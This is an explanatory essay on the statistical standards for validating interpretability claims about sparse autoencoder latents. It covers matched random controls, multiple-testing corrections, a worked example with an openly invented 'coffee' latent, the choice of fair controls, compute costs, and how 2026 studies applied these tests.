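Four common claims about a latent or a circuit sound alike but need different evidence:

| Claim | Minimum test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This latent responds to X | predict its activity on new text, including near misses | whether training had anything to do with it |
| The network learned X | run the same search on networks with random weights | whether the network uses what it learned |
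| The network uses X | change the latent, and compare with matched random latents | whether another pathway does the same job |
| Models in general do X | repeat with other seeds and other models | models unlike the ones tested |

Researchers don't have to establish these claims in a fixed order, and passing the test for one is little evidence for another. In AxBench, some directions detected a concept well but steered the model badly, and a direction can also steer well without being a good detector.

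*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether latents that are active before a particular word also help the model predict that word. The researchers trained SAEs on two small Pythia models and used separate data to label the latents and to test the labels. They labelled each latent with the next word that was most over-represented when it was active, and took the 150 strongest cases from each of four layers. They then removed each latent's contribution and checked whether the model got worse at predicting that word in particular. For comparison, they did the same with other latents from the same layer that were active about as often and as strongly.

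The team had enough data to test 405 of the 600 latents. The removal test supported 45% of the labels, against 0.5% for the matched latents. So the labels carried real causal information, but more than half failed. The labelling rule had earlier rejected all 16 fake features built to test it, but that result was of little use in predicting how many real labels would pass the removal test.

Some labels may have failed because of flaws in the test. To check whether the test could detect a real effect, the team also removed directions that they had calculated to affect a given word. The test detected 90% of them in the smaller model, but many of these directions had the wrong effect in the larger one, so the check couldn't confirm that the test worked there. When the researchers instead activated latents where those latents were normally inactive, 65% of the labels passed, and 70% passed at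 least one of the two tests. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence against a label unless the researcher has shown that the same intervention can succeed.

None of the four rows covers the separate claim that a new kind of SAE is good at finding features. For that, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* has a short protocol:

1. Train the three frozen baselines alongside the new SAE, with the same data and settings. Draw the frozen decoder's directions to vary like the model's activations, and draw the random parts of the other two evenly.
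2. Score all four on every metric used to argue that the SAE has learned meaningful features.
3. Use several seeds where feasible.
4. Read the gap on each metric separately, without a single verdict of pass or fail.

The last step suits the evidence, since the frozen versions did well on some measures and badly on others. But the protocol doesn't set a minimum gap, and developers of a new SAE will be tempted to decide that their own gap is large enough.

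### Testing the label "coffee"

Suppose that an explainer has read twenty excerpts and labelled a latent "coffee". All the numbers below are invented.

The researcher first writes down what she expects. The latent should be active on at least 60% of texts about coffee, including some that never use the word. At least 60% of the texts that activate it should be about coffee. It should be active on fewer than 10% of texts about tea or coffins, because "hot drinks" and "words beginning with *coff*" are the obvious alternative labels.

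She then collects text that the explainer hasn't seen:

- 200 texts about coffee, chosen by readers who don't know the latent's activations. The word "coffee" is missing from 80 of them.
- 200 texts drawn at random from those that activate the latent in a large body of ordinary writing. Readers judge whether each is about coffee. Because the sample comes from ordinary writing, false alarms have their natural weight.
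- 100 texts about tea and 100 about coffins.

The latent is active on 150 of the 200 coffee texts: 110 of the 120 with the word and 40 of the 80 without it. Of the 200 texts that activate it, 160 are about coffee. It is active on nine of the tea texts and two of the coffin texts. All the predictions hold, and the two main shares give

    F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.80 / (0.75 + 0.80) ≈ 0.77

To find out whether 0.77 is impressive, she draws 99 random directions in the same layer and sets a threshold for each so that it is active as often as the latent. The same explainer labels each direction from its top excerpts, and she scores each label in the same way. Suppose the random directions average 0.31, and two of them reach 0.77 or more. Then

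    p = (1 + 2) / (1 + 99) = 0.03

The p-value of 0.03 is correct if the researcher picked the latent before seeing any scores, but not if she tested 1,000 latents and is presenting one that scored well. For 1,000 latents, the Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. With 99 controls, the p-value can't go below 0.01, which is low enough for at most five latents. Testing 1,000 latents would require 19,999 controls.

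A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, aims to keep errors below about 5% of the labels she accepts. If 200 of the 1,000 latents beat all 99 controls, she can accept those 200, because chance alone would produce only about ten such results. The coffee latent, at 0.03, would qualify only if at least 600 latents did as well or better. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that the usual ways of validating latents don't control this error rate. It proposes controlling it with "knockoffs", artificial copies of the latents that keep their correlations with one another but have no connection of their own to the task.

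A p-value measures how rarely the controls do as well as the explanation, so a researcher should also report the effect size, which here is a score of 0.77 against an average of 0.31 for the controls. The comparison also has to use the right control. In the place-name experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a probe on the model's embeddings beat guessing by about 100 standard deviations before any layer had processed the names, so a large gap over guessing doesn't show that the layers contributed anything.

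So far she has shown that the latent responds to coffee better than a random direction usually responds to the theme it was labelled with. To claim that the network learned this, she could train SAEs on 20 copies of the network with random weights, choose the best coffee latent in each using separate texts, and compare scores on texts without the word "coffee". If the trained network's latent beats all 20, p is 0.048. To claim that the network uses the latent, she could remove its contribution on prompts such as "She ground the beans and made a pot of". If the probability of "coffee" falls by 0.20 on average, and by at most 0.04 when she removes any one of 99 equally active latents, p is 0.01. A claim about models in general requires repeating these tests on another model.

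She should also write down in advance which results would count against her claims, since afterwards it is easy to decide that coffins were always a reasonable exception. If the latent were active on 70 of the 100 coffin texts, the label would be wrong however low the p-value, because comparing it with random directions doesn't show which of two labels is better. If it were active on 118 of the 120 texts with the word and two of the 80 without it, the label should be "the word *coffee*", and the claim about learning would lose most of its support. If removing the latent had no more effect than removing a matched one, "coffee" could still correctly describe when it is active.

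### Choosing a fair control

Sceptics and defenders can both get the result they want by choosing the control. A direction drawn uniformly at random is usually easier to beat than one fitted to the model's activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other controls, each of which removes something different: resetting one block of layers, shuffling the labels, rotating a layer's activations at random, or using a copy of the model from partway through training.

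Some controls can't work for some methods. If a researcher rotates a layer's activations and then trains a new linear probe, the probe will do exactly as well as before, because it can learn the rotated direction. With a fixed SAE latent, the same rotation destroys the match between latent and activations, so almost any latent would do better on the original activations than on the rotated ones.

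The fairest control removes what the claim is about and changes as little else as possible. In the place-name experiment, testing a claim about the layers means randomizing them while keeping the trained embeddings, and testing a claim about the whole model means randomizing the embeddings too. Where the choice of control is debatable, reporting results from two is more informative than arguing over which one to use.

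### Cost and scale

Fully testing every latent in a large SAE is infeasible, but few people make claims about every latent. Testing 400 labels drawn at random from a million would be enough to estimate the share of reliable labels to within about five percentage points, and a researcher who wants to rely on one particular label can test that one. The amount of testing needed therefore depends on how many claims people make, and hardly at all on how many latents the SAE has.

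Many controls also need little compute. Rotating activations or shuffling labels takes no retraining, and researchers can reuse stored activations to measure uncertainty. Baselines that need training take more compute. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that each of its SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one high-end GPU. At that rate, a new design and its three baselines, with three seeds each, would take 144 hours, and the 20 random copies in the coffee example would take 240. A university group can afford that. For a collection like GemmaScope, three baselines per SAE would add between $630,000 and $1.05 million to Potts's estimate, so it would make more sense to train them for only a few layers.

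### Exploration and usefulness

Hardly anyone proposes applying strict tests to exploratory browsing, where they could discourage researchers from finding surprising latents. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work meant to generate hypotheses. Morcos and Leavitt call intuition an indispensable first step, though they advise readers to distrust a picture more the more intuitive it feels.

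The exemption for exploratory studies is hard to enforce, because a label from one looks the same as a tested label when someone else quotes it. Researchers can reduce this problem by exploring one part of the data freely and keeping the rest to test whatever they decide to publish. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* splits its data this way.

A different objection comes from the pragmatic view, which judges explanations by their usefulness instead of their truth. The dead-salmon paper largely shares this view but adds that a test of usefulness needs a baseline and a measure of uncertainty. A wrong label does no harm in a fixed task that anyone can check, such as finding texts about Italy with Kantamneni and colleagues' mislabelled latent. A wrong label matters when people use it to predict what the model will do in untested situations, as they would want to with a latent labelled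 "deception". Usefulness on past tasks is then a poor substitute for a correct label.

### What researchers did in 2026

Several of these standards appear in 2026 studies. Jacopin and *SAE-Audit* used random controls. The researchers who matched items in mathematics and code specified in advance a result that would make them drop their claim. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* combined separate test data, matched controls and a check that its intervention could succeed.

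These examples show that the tests can be done in practice, but most come from people already worried about false discoveries, so they are a poor guide to how common the tests are. In their audit, Bai and colleagues found that even basic reporting, such as giving a measure of uncertainty, was uneven.

Other standards still seem to be mainly proposals, including controlling the error rate across a whole SAE and routinely using the frozen baselines. The dead-salmon paper lists publicly registering analysis plans and pooling results across studies as future work. Reporting every explanation that fits is the furthest from practice, because researchers can find them all only in networks small enough to search exhaustively.
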